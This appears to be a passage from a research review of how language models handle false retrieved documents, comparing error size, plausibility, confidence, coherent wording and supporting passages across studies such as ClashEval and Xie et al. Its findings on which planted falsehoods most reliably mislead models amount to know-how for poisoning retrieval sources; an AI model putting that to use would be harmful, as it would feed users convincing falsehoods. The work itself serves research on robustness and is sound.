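Wu and colleagues plotted the context preference rate against the size of the alteration and fitted a straight line for each model and domain. The lines slope downwards, meaning that models followed the document less often as the alteration grew. Models that did better on the benchmark overall started from a lower rate and had a steeper slope. For the same size of alteration, Claude Opus followed false documents about 30% less often than GPT-4o. The paper's tables don't list the rates by size, so the graphs are the only evidence for the trend.

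The trend is harder to interpret because of the inconsistency, described earlier, over whether the graphs' horizontal axis measures deviation from the model's prior or from the reference answer. GPT-4o's prior was wrong on more than half of the questions, and for those a graph of deviation from the reference doesn't show how far a document was from the model's belief.

The graphs also seem to include true documents. The graphs for names and places have four categories, but the researchers made only three kinds of alteration, so the remaining category is presumably the unaltered text. Models followed correct documents very often, so including them would tilt the line downwards even if models accepted slight, significant and comical errors equally often. The examples in the paper suggest that, among false documents, models do accept larger errors less often, but the slope of the line probably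 overstates the effect.

#### Answers that don't fit the trend

On the olanzapine question, GPT-4o followed the trend when it rejected 300 mg, but not when it accepted 45 mg while rejecting 12 mg.

GPT-4o's responses to a question about speed skating are stranger. It gave the men's Olympic record for 10,000 metres as 49.45 seconds, which matched the benchmark's reference answer. It then accepted documents that gave 19.618 seconds, 1 minute 13.567 seconds and 8 minutes 10.450 seconds, and rejected only the one that gave 4.904 seconds. So it accepted a time about ten times its original answer but rejected one about a tenth of it.

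However, the reference answer is impossible. Skating 10,000 metres in 49.45 seconds would require a speed of about 728 km/h, and elite skaters take more than ten minutes. The document with the supposed tenfold error was therefore closer to a realistic time than the reference was. This may be why GPT-4o accepted it, although the model also accepted 19.618 seconds, which is even less realistic than its own answer. A document whose number is further from the reference answer isn't always less plausible.

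The direction of the error mattered in a question about the year Frank Thompson Jr. became chairman of a US House committee. The reference answer was 1976, and GPT-4o's prior answer was 1975. GPT-4o accepted 1965 when the document gave that year, but it answered 1977 when the document gave 1987, which is equally far from the reference. When the document gave 1899 or 2053, it went back to 1975.

GPT-4o sometimes recovered the correct name from an absurd one. Asked for Whitney Jones's doubles partner at a 2007 tennis tournament, it wrongly named Tatiana Poutchek from memory. When the document gave "Sandy Bubbleyumya", it correctly answered Sandy Gumulya. Asked for a birthplace, it answered Kharkiv from memory, but when the document gave "Simpsonsopolis", it answered Simferopol, the correct city. The comical names keep part of the original, and the rest of the excerpt may have supplied more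 clues. Some of the apparent resistance to comical errors may therefore come from models working out the original name, which wouldn't help against a falsehood that leaves no such clues.

### The effect of confidence

A model's confidence in its own answer also affects whether it follows a document. Wu and colleagues sorted the model's answers from memory into ten bands by their average token probability and measured how often the model followed the document in each band. The rate fell as confidence rose in all six domains, with slopes between −0.1 and −0.45. At these slopes, raising the model's confidence from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the rate by 4 to 18 percentage points.

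The researchers plotted confidence and size of error separately, so their results don't show how the two interact. A confident model might resist both small and large errors, or only large ones.

Confidence protects a model from falsehoods only if its confident answers are usually right. GPT-4o's confidence predicted its accuracy poorly across domains.

| Domain | GPT-4o's average confidence | Correct from memory |
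|---|---|---|
| Places | 0.88 | 57.5% |
| Names | 0.85 | 44.5% |
| Drug dosages | 0.82 | 57.8% |
| Years | 0.77 | 54.0% |
| Sports records | 0.50 | 62.8% |
| News | 0.47 | 8.8% |

The model was most accurate on sports records, where its confidence was among the lowest. The answer format may explain part of that low confidence, since a time given to the hundredth of a second has several digits the model could get wrong. On names, its confidence was high, but it was wrong more often than right. That confidence would often have led it to reject a correction.

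*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* found a similar effect in newer models. It took 450 questions from PopQA and used the monthly Wikipedia page views of each question's subject to estimate how well models know the answer. Each model first answered from memory. In the next turn, it saw a one-sentence document with a different answer, followed by the same question. The table shows how often models switched to the document's answer for the least-viewed and most-viewed thirds of subjects.

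| Model | Least viewed third | Most viewed third |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.3% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.6% | 71.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.6% | 53.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 64.4% | 43.4% |

Models kept their answers about well-known facts more often, but four of the five still abandoned most of their answers about the best-known subjects. Page views are only a rough proxy for confidence. The figures also include questions that the model had answered wrongly from memory, so some switches replaced wrong answers.

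The effect of popularity nearly disappeared when models saw the false sentence without first giving their own answer. GPT-5.5 then followed the false sentence 98.4% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1% of the time. Ordinary RAG systems usually don't ask for the model's own answer first either, since they put the documents and the question into one prompt. A well-known fact may therefore get less protection in practice than the table suggests.

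### Using confidence to choose an answer

Wu and colleagues also tried to use confidence to correct the model's choices. Their program has the model answer each question with and without the document, then returns the answer whose tokens have the higher average probability.

The raw probabilities turned out to be hard to compare. Those for answers from memory were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, while those for answers based on a document were heavily skewed. The researchers therefore made a calibrated version that compares percentiles. Suppose an answer from memory has a probability of 0.80, which is higher than 70% of all answers from memory. The answer based on the document has a probability of 0.95, but this is higher than only 40% of such answers. The raw rule picks the document's answer and the calibrated rule picks the model's own. (These figures are invented.)

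The results for GPT-4o were:

| | No correction | Raw probabilities | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 61.5% | 69.3% | 75.4% |
| Wrongly followed the document | 30.4% | 19.4% | 10.7% |
| Wrongly kept its own answer | 2.1% | 4.3% | 8.5% |

For comparison, the researchers replaced answers at random with the model's answer from memory until GPT-4o wrongly kept its own answer equally often. Accuracy was then only 57.5%, so the probabilities carry useful information.

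The percentages in the table make both the benefit and the harm look smaller than they are. The 30.4% in the first column is half the 60.8% reported earlier for the same behaviour, which is consistent if the table pools equal numbers of cases where only the model was right and cases where only the document was right. Doubling the table's percentages then gives the rate within each group. The calibrated correction cut GPT-4o's rate of following false documents from 60.8% to about 21%, but raised the rate at which the model rejected correct documents in favour of its own wrong answer from about 4% to 17%.

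Whether this is a good trade depends on how often the document is the one at fault. Let *q* be the share of conflicts in which the document is false and the model is right, and assume that in all the others the document is right. If the rates stay the same and answers that match neither side are left out, GPT-4o chooses the wrong side with the following frequencies:

$$\text{uncorrected: } 0.608q + 0.041(1-q) \qquad \text{corrected: } 0.214q + 0.170(1-q)$$

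The two are equal when *q* is about 0.25. Below that, the correction causes more errors than it prevents. If only 5% of conflicts came from false documents, GPT-4o would choose wrongly in about 7% of conflicts without the correction and 17% with it.

The model's memory was right in 47.4% of such conflicts in the ordinary search results that Wang and colleagues studied, so a correction of this kind might help there. It would be a poor choice for new regulations or internal manuals, where the model's memory is rarely more accurate than the document.

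Weaker models wrongly kept their own answers more often. With the calibrated correction, Llama 3 did so in 18.8% of all cases, or about 38% of those in which only the document was right. The method also requires access to the model's token probabilities.

Wu and colleagues didn't report the gain by size of error, so it isn't known whether the correction helps against near-prior falsehoods. The program never compares the document's figure with the model's. It rejects a falsehood only if the model repeats it with relatively low confidence, and a model may well have less confidence when repeating an absurd dose than a believable one. If so, most of the improvement would come from crude errors.

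### Plausible and implausible contradictions

Sun and colleagues measured the size of an error by its plausibility rather than by numerical distance, comparing plausible with implausible contradictions. The plausible ones were documented rival answers from existing datasets, not planted errors. The researchers made the implausible ones by having GPT-4o rewrite the passages that supported the model's belief. In an example from the rewriting instructions, one source dates the US Navy's first use of the Whitehead torpedo to 1892, another dates it to 1894, and the implausible version dates it to 1752.

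The researchers turned each question into a four-option multiple-choice question. When they told the models to ignore the passage and answer from their own knowledge, all six scored lower with a plausible contradiction than with an implausible one.

| Model | Passage agrees with the model | Implausible contradiction | Plausible contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 55.7% | 31.2% | 11.9% |
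| OLMo2-13B | 57.5% | 50.4% | 31.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 62.6% | 51.4% | 18.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.7% | 48.4% | 25.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.8% | 62.5% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 89.2% | 71.8% | 33.7% |

GPT-5.2, by far the most capable of the six models, scored highest when there was no conflict, but its score also fell the most when the contradiction was plausible. Mistral-7B did worst with plausible contradictions whether the instructions were worded weakly, neutrally or strongly.

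This matches the direction of the trend in *ClashEval*, but two levels are too few to show the shape of the relationship. GPT-4o was also told to remove any explanations when writing the implausible passages, so some of the difference may come from the missing explanations rather than the implausible claim.

The effect of plausibility also depended on the task. When the researchers told models to answer only from the passage, three of the five smaller models did better with plausible contradictions, while Mistral-7B and OLMo2-7B did better with implausible ones. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with an implausible contradiction than with a passage that matched its own knowledge, so that knowledge still affected its answers despite the instructions.

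In another test, closer to ordinary RAG, the models received two passages, one that agreed with their belief and one that contradicted it, and had to report both answers. With partial credit for naming one of the two, GPT-5.2 scored 66.6 out of 100 when the contradiction was implausible and 59.7 when it was plausible. On a stricter score with no partial credit, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and the two OLMo2 models selected exactly the two expected answers in 3.4% to 14.3% of cases when the contradiction was implausible. They did so in at most 1.3% of cases when it was plausible, so a user of such a system would rarely learn that the sources disagreed.

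#### Errors in the scoring

The way researchers score answers can exaggerate the effect of size. Sun and colleagues asked GPT-4o to grade free-text answers against the answer in the passage, and two people graded the same 50 answers. The two people agreed with each other more closely than GPT-4o agreed with them. Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, was 0.90 between the people and 0.79 between GPT-4o and the people. One passage recommended sandpaper and motor oil for toothache. The answering model repeated this as instructed, but GPT-4o marked the answer wrong because the advice was dangerous.

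A grader that does this will record some absurd falsehoods as rejected when the model accepted them. It is less likely to make this mistake with plausible falsehoods, so the results will exaggerate how much less persuasive absurd errors are. Sun and colleagues used multiple-choice questions in their main experiments to avoid this problem.

In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), models wrote text from structured data about Czech and Slovak subjects, some of it factual and some counterfactual. The difference in scores between the two depended heavily on the grader. With Kimi K3, texts based on counterfactual data scored only 0.05 points lower on a scale from 1 to 5. With DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, the gap was three to four times as large. The researchers chose Kimi K3 as the main grader because it agreed better with human annotators.

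### Evidence from newer models

No one seems to have published a repeat of the graded *ClashEval* test on models from 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear whether newer models still accept small errors more readily than large ones, and by how much. Several studies give partial evidence.

*Three Regimes* drew its false answers at random from other entries of the same type, such as another film's director, so it didn't control how plausible they were. Some were impossible. One document said that *Breaking Bad*, a series that began in 2008, was directed by John Farrow, a film-maker who had died decades earlier. Llama 4 Maverick rejected this and a few similar claims, but most of the 60 false documents it rejected without first giving its own answer had no such obvious flaw. They mostly concerned facts it could already recall.

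The instruction had a much larger effect than popularity in that study. When the prompt told models to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence only 6.1% of the time. This looks far better than GPT-5.2's score of 33.7% with plausible contradictions under a similar instruction. The newer model may be better at following such instructions. But the random substitutes are probably less believable than Sun and colleagues' documented rival answers, and only the *Three Regimes* prompt warned of errors. Separating these explanations would require a test that varies plausibility on the same model.

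According to *MillStone* (2025), the 2024 benchmark *ConflictBank* showed that contradictions that seem reasonable and are close to what a model knows confuse it more than explicit factual errors do. *EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that false knowledge inserted into a model takes hold more easily when it resembles a plausible real-world update, although its tests concern edited models rather than retrieved documents.

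The size of an error seems to matter much less when a model only has to compare two texts. In *NumPert*, Aarnes and Setty (2025) showed models a claim with an altered number together with the evidence against it. GPT-5 rejected 93.5% of claims with an approximate but wrong number and 89.2% of those with a random number of the same length. Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 95.3% and 96.7%, respectively. These models could evidently notice a modest numerical difference when given the correct figure. In a RAG system with one altered page, the model isn't given that figure and can only compare the page with its memory.

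## How coherent wording and supporting evidence affect acceptance

The text around a false claim also affects whether a model repeats it. Early evidence comes from the two studies that *Three Regimes* compared, one using swapped names and the other using newly written passages.

### Swapping one name in a passage

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) used a program to create such conflicts. It took questions whose answer was a person, place, organisation, date or number, replaced that answer throughout the supporting passage with another of the same type, and left the rest of the passage unchanged. In one example, the United States declares war on Taiwan, instead of Germany, on 6 April 1917.

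The researchers used only questions that a model had answered correctly with the original passage. They then calculated a memorization ratio:

$$M = \frac{f_m}{f_m + f_c}$$

Here *f_m* is how often the model gives the answer from memory, and *f_c* is how often it gives the answer in the contrary passage. The ratio excludes replies that match neither answer. Among the remaining replies, it equals one minus the context preference rate.

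The researchers had trained their main model, T5, to answer questions from Natural Questions. Its memorization ratio depended heavily on whether it had seen the answer during that training.

| Questions | Memorization ratio |
|---|---|
| Used in training | 29.5% |
| New, but with answers that appeared in training | 27.1% |
| New, with answers that did not appear in training | 1.5% |
| News questions from another dataset | 9.3% |

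The ratio also grew with model size. On the first two kinds of question, it rose from under 15% for the smallest version of T5 to at least 50% for the largest. The 47% figure that *Three Regimes* takes from this work is therefore one value from a wide range.

A low ratio didn't mean that the model read the passage accurately. Many replies matched neither answer. The researchers examined 40 of these from the same-type substitutions and found that the model had invented nearly half. For example, when the passage gave "Chile" as the meaning of "el pollo loco", the model answered "the oiled bird".

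Longpre and colleagues also tried nonsensical substitutions, such as the United Nations guarding the gates of heaven in place of Saint Peter. When they replaced a number or date with a name, T5 kept its original answer at least 83% of the time on questions similar to those it was trained on. The model may have reacted to the awkward wording as much as to the absurdity, since human graders judged only 16% of the nonsensical passages fluent, compared with 84% of those with same-type substitutions.

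### Passages written around the contrary answer

Xie et al. suspected that models resisted passages with swapped names because the swaps made the text incoherent. To test this, they first established each model's own answer, then compared swapped passages with ones ChatGPT had written from scratch to support a contrary answer.

1. The model answered a question without any document and wrote an explanation. The researchers discarded questions it declined to answer but kept its wrong answers, since these were also beliefs.
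2. The researchers chose a contrary answer, and ChatGPT wrote a supporting passage.
3. An NLI model checked that the explanation and the contrary passage each supported the intended answer. In a manual check of 200 examples, it was right 99% of the time.
4. The model answered the question again with its own explanation in view. If its answer changed, the researchers dropped the question. This removed 4.7% of the PopQA questions tested at this stage for ChatGPT and 3.9% for GPT-4.

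Of PopQA's 14,267 questions, about 7,950 were usable for ChatGPT and 9,544 for GPT-4, both March 2023 versions. In the tests, each model chose between its own answer, the contrary answer and "uncertain".

The models often kept their own answers when the passages had swapped names, even though they were instructed to use the passage. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and PaLM2 did this most, and the larger versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna did it more than the smaller ones. The models rarely kept their own answers when the passages were freshly written. When the only evidence was two contrary passages, the memorization ratio on PopQA was 3.7% for ChatGPT and 8.9% for GPT-4, and ranged from 1.7% to 15.8% across all eight models.

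The effect was weaker on StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that require several steps of reasoning. The ratio was 13.0% for GPT-4 and 44.9% for Vicuna-7B, a small open model.

These ratios measure how often models changed their answers, not how often they accepted a falsehood. Without documents, ChatGPT answered 44.4% of the PopQA questions wrongly and GPT-4 48.7%. In those cases, the contrary passage supported the correct answer. For example, one model answered that Martin Ransohoff produced *The Cardinal*, and the contrary passage correctly named Otto Preminger.

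Xie et al. don't report separate ratios for true and false passages, but we can estimate a rough upper bound for the false ones. Suppose half of the contrary passages were false, and the models kept their own answers only when shown those. The ratio for false passages would then be about 7% for ChatGPT and 18% for GPT-4, so both models would still have accepted most of the falsehoods.

### Why a crude edit can fail

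In one of Xie et al.'s swapped passages, London is the capital of the United States and has the Washington Monument. ChatGPT still answered Washington, D.C. Although the altered name supports London, the monument is evidence for the original answer.

A simple calculation with odds shows how such details could matter. Let *O* be the odds of the contrary answer against the remembered one before reading, *c* the weight of the explicit claim, and *d₁* to *dₙ* the weights of the surrounding details:

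$$O_{\text{after}} = O \times c \times d_1 \times d_2 \times \dots \times d_n$$

A detail has a weight below 1 if it fits the remembered answer better, above 1 if it fits the contrary answer better, and 1 if it fits both equally well. Suppose the odds start at 50 to 1 against London and the explicit claim has a weight of 200. The odds are then 4 to 1 in favour of London. If the monument has a weight of 1/20, the odds become 5 to 1 in favour of Washington. These numbers are invented, and a language model doesn't necessarily weigh evidence this way.

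In a passage written from scratch, the details mostly support the contrary answer, so they add to the claim's effect. In a genuine page with a small edit, the details often favor neither answer. On the museum page where 1874 was changed to 1876, the descriptions of the building and its collection fit both years equally well, so they have a weight of about 1 and do nothing to offset the false date. If the page also mentions that the museum celebrated its fiftieth anniversary in 1924, that detail supports 1874.

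The number of altered words matters less than whether the remaining text distinguishes the original answer from its replacement. Longpre and colleagues picked replacements at random from answers of the same type, so many differed greatly from the originals. Their results don't show that models would resist a more similar replacement that fits the surrounding text.

The explanation is also partly untested, because Xie et al. inferred it from examples like the one about London. A direct test would keep the swapped name and remove only the details that point to the original answer.

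### One sentence against a full passage

*Memory vs. Context?*, published in September 2026, tested the effect of added supporting text on 31 open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters, from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families. Each model answered 2,146 questions on subjects such as capitals, authors and company founders. Each question came with either a single false sentence or a coherent passage of about 120 tokens elaborating on the same claim.

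The passage raised the probability of the false in-context answer on every model. The median increase was 0.19, or 19 percentage points, and the range was 0.01 to 0.57. These five models show the spread:

| Model | Followed one sentence | Followed a coherent passage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 94% | 95% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 76% | 97% |
| Qwen3-32B | 48% | 94% |
| Qwen3-Base-8B | 39% | 97% |
| Ministral-3 Instruct 14B | 44% | 75% |

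The increases were smallest in models that already followed the single sentence more than 90% of the time and so had little room to rise. With the coherent passage, 27 of the 31 models followed the false claim in at least 90% of cases.

Larger models generally relied more on memory than smaller ones when they saw only one sentence, as in the earlier studies. Within the Qwen3 family, the full, coherent passage removed almost all of this difference. Qwen3-32B followed the single sentence far less often than Qwen3-0.6B, but the two were only three points apart with the passage.

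Some of the increase may come from length rather than coherence, because the 120-token passage is longer than a single sentence. As a test of length, inserting 128 tokens of unrelated prose about plant cells between the false sentence and the question raised the acceptance rate for Pythia-2.8B from 29% to 93%, but lowered it by 28 points for Qwen3-4B and by 39 points for the 3B base version of Ministral-3. Added length therefore can't explain why the coherent passage raised the rate for every model.

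Repetition is harder to rule out, because a passage that elaborates on a claim may state it more than once. When the false sentence appeared twice, every Pythia model followed it 85% to 97% of the time. The researchers didn't run this test on the other model families, so it isn't clear how much of the increase came from supporting details and how much from repetition of the answer.

For the smallest models, the score may not measure acceptance. Pythia-160M chose the false capital in 96% of cases when the sentence asserted it and in 97% when the sentence denied it, so it was apparently copying the nearest city name. Pythia-12B's rate fell from 51% when the sentence asserted the false capital to 9% when the sentence denied it.

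The wording of the question also had a large effect. Qwen3-14B never gave the remembered capital in the standard question-and-answer format, but gave it 95% of the time when completing a sentence that began with "Of course". The exact rates are therefore weak evidence of how a deployed assistant would behave. The tests also used plain text without chat formatting and limited answers to ten tokens, too few for reasoning models to work through the conflict.

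### Coherence is not nearness

A passage is coherent if its sentences fit together and support the same answer. A claim is near if it fits what the model already believes. A passage can be coherent without making a near claim, and vice versa.

| | Claim near the belief | Claim far from the belief |
|---|---|---|
| Details fit the claim | The museum opened in 1876, and nothing else on the page depends on the year | Néma is the capital of the Kingdom of France and has the royal palace |
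| Details point to the original answer | The museum opened in 1876 and had its fiftieth anniversary in 1924 | London is the capital of the United States and has the Washington Monument |

The Néma example comes from Xie et al.'s data, which includes coherent passages that are far from the truth. Néma is a town in Mauritania, but the passage cites a French government website and describes a royal palace, museums and galleries there. Another passage credits a Vivaldi opera to Yasunori Mitsuda, a composer of video-game music, and describes its premiere in Milan in 2019.

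When a model's own answer was correct, Xie et al. took the contrary answer from another PopQA entry with the same relation, such as another capital, without selecting for similarity to the correct answer. The low memorization ratios they found therefore show that models can accept falsehoods quite unlike the correct answer when the passage is coherent, but not that similarity to the correct answer made falsehoods more convincing.

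Models didn't always accept coherent passages that contradicted their beliefs. Xie et al. examined 50 cases in which models kept their own answers. In 34 of them, the passage was ambiguous, the claim contradicted common sense or the question gave away the answer. One passage argued that snow is black. Another described EuroBasket 1953 as partly a cycling competition, although the name suggests basketball.

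In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro on three sets of passages. They used only questions that all five models could answer correctly from memory, so every passage that contradicted those answers was false.

Models were tested on three sets of passages containing falsehoods. The first came from Xie et al., and the second, FaithEval, contained overtly false claims. For the third, one language model picked the most plausible wrong option for each of a set of specialist exam questions, and another wrote an article supporting it. The models tested adopted the false answer most often with these articles, particularly in psychology, and least often with FaithEval. They followed the passages from Xie et al. in most cases, so coherent falsehoods still mislead more recent models.

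This ordering suggests that plausibility matters even when all the passages are written to support their claims. The comparison isn't exact, because the sets contain different questions. A model's confidence may be lower on a specialist exam question than on an everyday fact, even if it answers both correctly.

In a second experiment, Luo and colleagues put false documents into writing tasks, such as updating a hospital protocol. As the documents became more plausible, the share of replies that mentioned a conflict fell from nearly 100% to about 25%. The same five models produced the plausibility scores, so the result is partly circular, because a model is unlikely to flag a claim it rates as plausible. Using ratings from subject experts would make this a better test.

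More supporting detail didn't always make models more likely to accept a falsehood. Luo and colleagues presented each false claim as a casual social-media post, an encyclopedia-style article and a formal paper. Four models carried out the writing task at similar rates for all three, but Claude Sonnet 5 did so less often as the document became more formal. The researchers suggest that the longer documents contained more invented detail. Each added detail can support a false claim, but it can also give a knowledgeable model something else to dispute.

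### Evidence on both sides

A retriever usually supplies several passages, and some may support the model's belief. Xie et al. tested this situation by combining passages for and against each model's answer. The table gives the memorization ratio on PopQA.

| Passages for the model's answer | Passages against it | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3.7% | 8.9% |
| 1 | 2 | 30.0% | 50.3% |
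| 1 | 1 | 43.0% | 65.4% |
| 2 | 2 | 63.3% | 75.4% |
| 2 | 1 | 86.2% | 91.0% |
| 2 | 0 | 99.8% | 99.8% |

Xie et al. describe the results as a strong confirmation bias, a preference for evidence that agrees with an existing belief. The rise from 3.7% to 43.0% isn't good evidence for this by itself, because a reader with no bias would also move from nearly 0% to 50% after seeing one passage on each side. ChatGPT chose the contrary answer slightly more often than its own. But GPT-4 favoured its own answer, and kept it about half the time even when two passages opposed it and only one supported it.

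Another table in the paper lists GPT-4's ratio with one passage on each side as 61.9%, not 65.4%. The difference may come from the "uncertain" replies, which made up 5.3% of the total. Including them in the denominator lowers 65.4% to 61.9%.

A test with very short evidence shows the bias more clearly. Xie et al. replaced one of the two passages with its bare answer. When they shortened the contrary passage, the share of replies in which ChatGPT chose the contrary answer fell from 56.7% to 18.8%. When they shortened the supporting passage instead, ChatGPT chose its own answer about as often as before (43.9%, compared with 42.7%), even though that answer no longer came with an explanation.

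*Three Regimes* found that GPT-5.5 can still accept a bare claim when nothing competes with it. The need for supporting detail seems to depend on what else the model is given, although these results come from models three years apart.

GPT-4 may also have preferred the supporting passage for its style, because that passage was GPT-4's own explanation, while ChatGPT wrote the contrary one. A pilot test on 1,000 examples makes this less likely, as it found that models were equally receptive to contrary passages by ChatGPT and GPT-4.

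The order of the passages mattered more than the bias for some models. Llama2-7B had a memorization ratio of 33.3% when the supporting passage came first and 82.8% when the contrary passage came first, because it favoured whichever came last. PaLM2 showed the same pattern, with ratios of 38.6% and 72.2%. GPT-4's ratio changed by less than two points. In a RAG system with an order-sensitive model, the retriever's ranking could determine which passage the model follows.

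On StrategyQA, Xie et al. also split the passage that ChatGPT had followed into separate facts and left the opposing passage whole. ChatGPT then switched to the opposing side in 38.2% of examples. RAG systems routinely split documents into chunks, so a model could accept a false explanation that fits in one chunk over a true one spread across several.

Confirmation bias helps a model reject a planted page only if the model's belief is correct and another passage supports it. If the planted page matches a mistaken belief, as in the olanzapine example from *ClashEval*, the same bias makes the model more likely to accept the page.

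Each passage in the experiment also supported only one answer, so the model could choose between the two answers. An otherwise accurate page with one altered fact doesn't offer that choice, because its true sentences concern other facts and the correct value may not appear anywhere. Xie et al.'s results therefore don't show whether accurate surrounding text makes a model more or less likely to accept the altered fact.

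## Altered numbers and dates

In the swapped passage about London, the mention of the Washington Monument was still a clue to the original answer. A changed figure, such as the museum's opening year, often leaves no such clue unless the page also gives a related figure that conflicts with it.

### A worked example

The British mathematician Alan Turing was born in June 1912 and died in June 1954, aged 41. Suppose a page gives 1956 as the year of his death.

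If the page also gives his age, simple arithmetic exposes the change. For someone born in year *b* who died in year *d*, the age at death *a* depends on whether they had reached their birthday that year:

$$a = d - b \quad \text{or} \quad a = d - b - 1$$

The age given on the page fits a death in 1954, when a man born in 1912 would have been 41 or 42, but not one in 1956, when he would have been 43 or 44. If the page leaves out his age, a death in 1956 is also consistent with his birth year.

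Giving the age doesn't expose every wrong year. A man born in 1912 who died at 41 could have died in 1953 or 1954, so a page that wrongly said Turing died in 1953 would pass. Exact dates would rule out 1953, because Turing died on 7 June, before his birthday on 23 June, and would have been only 40. But a page that gave 1956 and an age of 43 would pass even with exact dates, because the wrong year and the wrong age are consistent with each other.

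The arithmetic also doesn't show which number is wrong. If a page says Turing was born in 1912 and died in 1956 at age 41, changing either the birth year to 1914 or the death year to 1954 would make it consistent. To locate the error, a checker needs another fact, such as a statement that Turing died two years after his conviction in 1952.

### What internal constraints can catch

Other constraints work in the same way. Each one compares a figure with something else in the document or with a general rule.

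| Constraint | Example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Sums | 95 passengers and 5 crew make 100 people | Figures that aren't part of a total, and changes that cancel out |
| Units | A boat is 26 feet (8 metres) long | Changes hidden by rounding, since 25 and 27 feet also round to 8 metres |
| Ages and durations | Born in 1912, died in 1954, aged 41 | Errors of a year when exact dates are missing |
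| Order of events | Turing took a post in Manchester in 1948, so he can't have died before then | Any wrong year after 1948 |
| Allowed ranges | A share of a whole can't exceed 100% | Any wrong value within the range |

A range check would have caught the impossible speed-skating record in *ClashEval*, but it wouldn't catch a typical near-prior falsehood, which by definition has a believable value. Altered values in regulations, such as the building regulations discussed later, are also difficult to detect, because a document may state a limit only once and give no other figure that depends on it.

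The words around a number can also constrain it. *Numerically Grounded Language Models for Semantic Error Correction* (2016) trained models to detect words that disagreed with the numbers in clinical reports. It left correcting the numbers themselves to future work.

A program can apply these rules reliably once it has extracted the right values. Language models apply them less reliably, although reasoning models seem much better at it. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) gave models contradictory statements about the relative positions of fictional places and let them report the inconsistency. GPT-4o did so in 15% of 380 cases, DeepSeek-R1 in 58% and o4-mini in 99%. The task resembles checking the order of events, but it used positions rather than dates.

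Contradictions are harder to find in long documents, where nobody has pointed out which statements to compare. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026) tested GPT-4o on documents in which one sentence contradicted the rest. GPT-4o flagged 79% of these documents, but also 30% of the consistent ones. These rates combine eight types of contradiction, one of which was numerical mismatches.

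*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested models on scientific manuscripts with planted errors and reported numerical contradictions separately. Given only the text, Qwen2.5-VL detected 1% of these contradictions and Pixtral-Large detected 36%. Asking for verification in the prompt raised the detection rate across all error types from 12.1% to 22.2%. Both models are now old, and newer reasoning models would probably do better.

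### Checking altered claims against evidence

For *NumPert*, the 2025 study mentioned earlier, Aarnes and Setty took real claims and evidence from QuanTemp, a collection of fact-checks of numerical claims. They removed the fact-checkers' summaries so that models had to judge each claim from the evidence. The unaltered set had 260 true claims and 604 false ones. They then changed the numbers in the claims in six ways and left the evidence unchanged.

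| Type of change | Original | Version that stays true | Version that becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number in words | 12 | twelve | fifteen |
| Approximation | 1,025 dollars | about 1,000 dollars | about 1,200 dollars |
| Range | 25 percent | between 20 and 30 percent | between 30 and 40 percent |
| Random replacement | 100,000 | none | 423,823 |
| Negative number | 4% | none | −4% |
| Masking | 100,000 | none | digits hidden by # symbols |

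The main results cover eight models, some tested both with and without reasoning. The researchers used three prompts. One contained only instructions, another added two worked examples, and a third added six short claims with altered numbers, each labelled false.

#### Changes that made a true claim false

The table shows how often five of the models correctly rejected the altered claim when given only instructions. Of these five, only GPT-5 used reasoning.

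| Model | In words | Approximation | Range | Random | Negative | Masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.4% | 93.5% | 92.0% | 89.2% | 33.3% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.6% | 95.3% | 93.1% | 96.7% | 54.9% | 25.8% |
| GPT-4o | 73.2% | 88.8% | 91.5% | 90.6% | 47.1% | 19.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.5% | 87.6% | 82.4% | 91.1% | 62.7% | 10.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56.8% | 68.2% | 75.0% | 78.9% | 25.5% | 11.3% |

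The last two columns have little to do with plausible falsehoods. Models often treated a minus sign as a typo. A masked claim contains no wrong figure, and models often treated the mask as a blank to fill in from the evidence.

The first two columns are more relevant. According to the paper's appendix, the wrong numbers written as words were 10% above the originals, while the wrong approximations differed by 40% or 50% before rounding. Every model caught fewer of the wrong numbers written as words. Smaller errors may be harder to catch, but numbers written as words may also be harder to compare with digits. Some of the paper's examples also show larger changes than the appendix describes, so this is weak evidence about the effect of error size.

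The models' reasoning sometimes identified a difference but dismissed it. In one claim, New York received $13,200 in federal money per COVID-19 case, but the figure in the evidence was $12,000. Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning called the discrepancies minor and accepted the claim. A user who needs the exact amount would want the claim rejected.

#### Changes that left the claim true

A model can reject many altered claims by being strict about all claims. The second table shows how often the same models accepted true claims whose numbers the researchers had restated correctly.

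| Model | In words | Approximation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77.0% | 75.3% | 73.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.8% | 60.7% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.4% | 71.8% | 70.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 93.0% | 81.2% | 79.8% |

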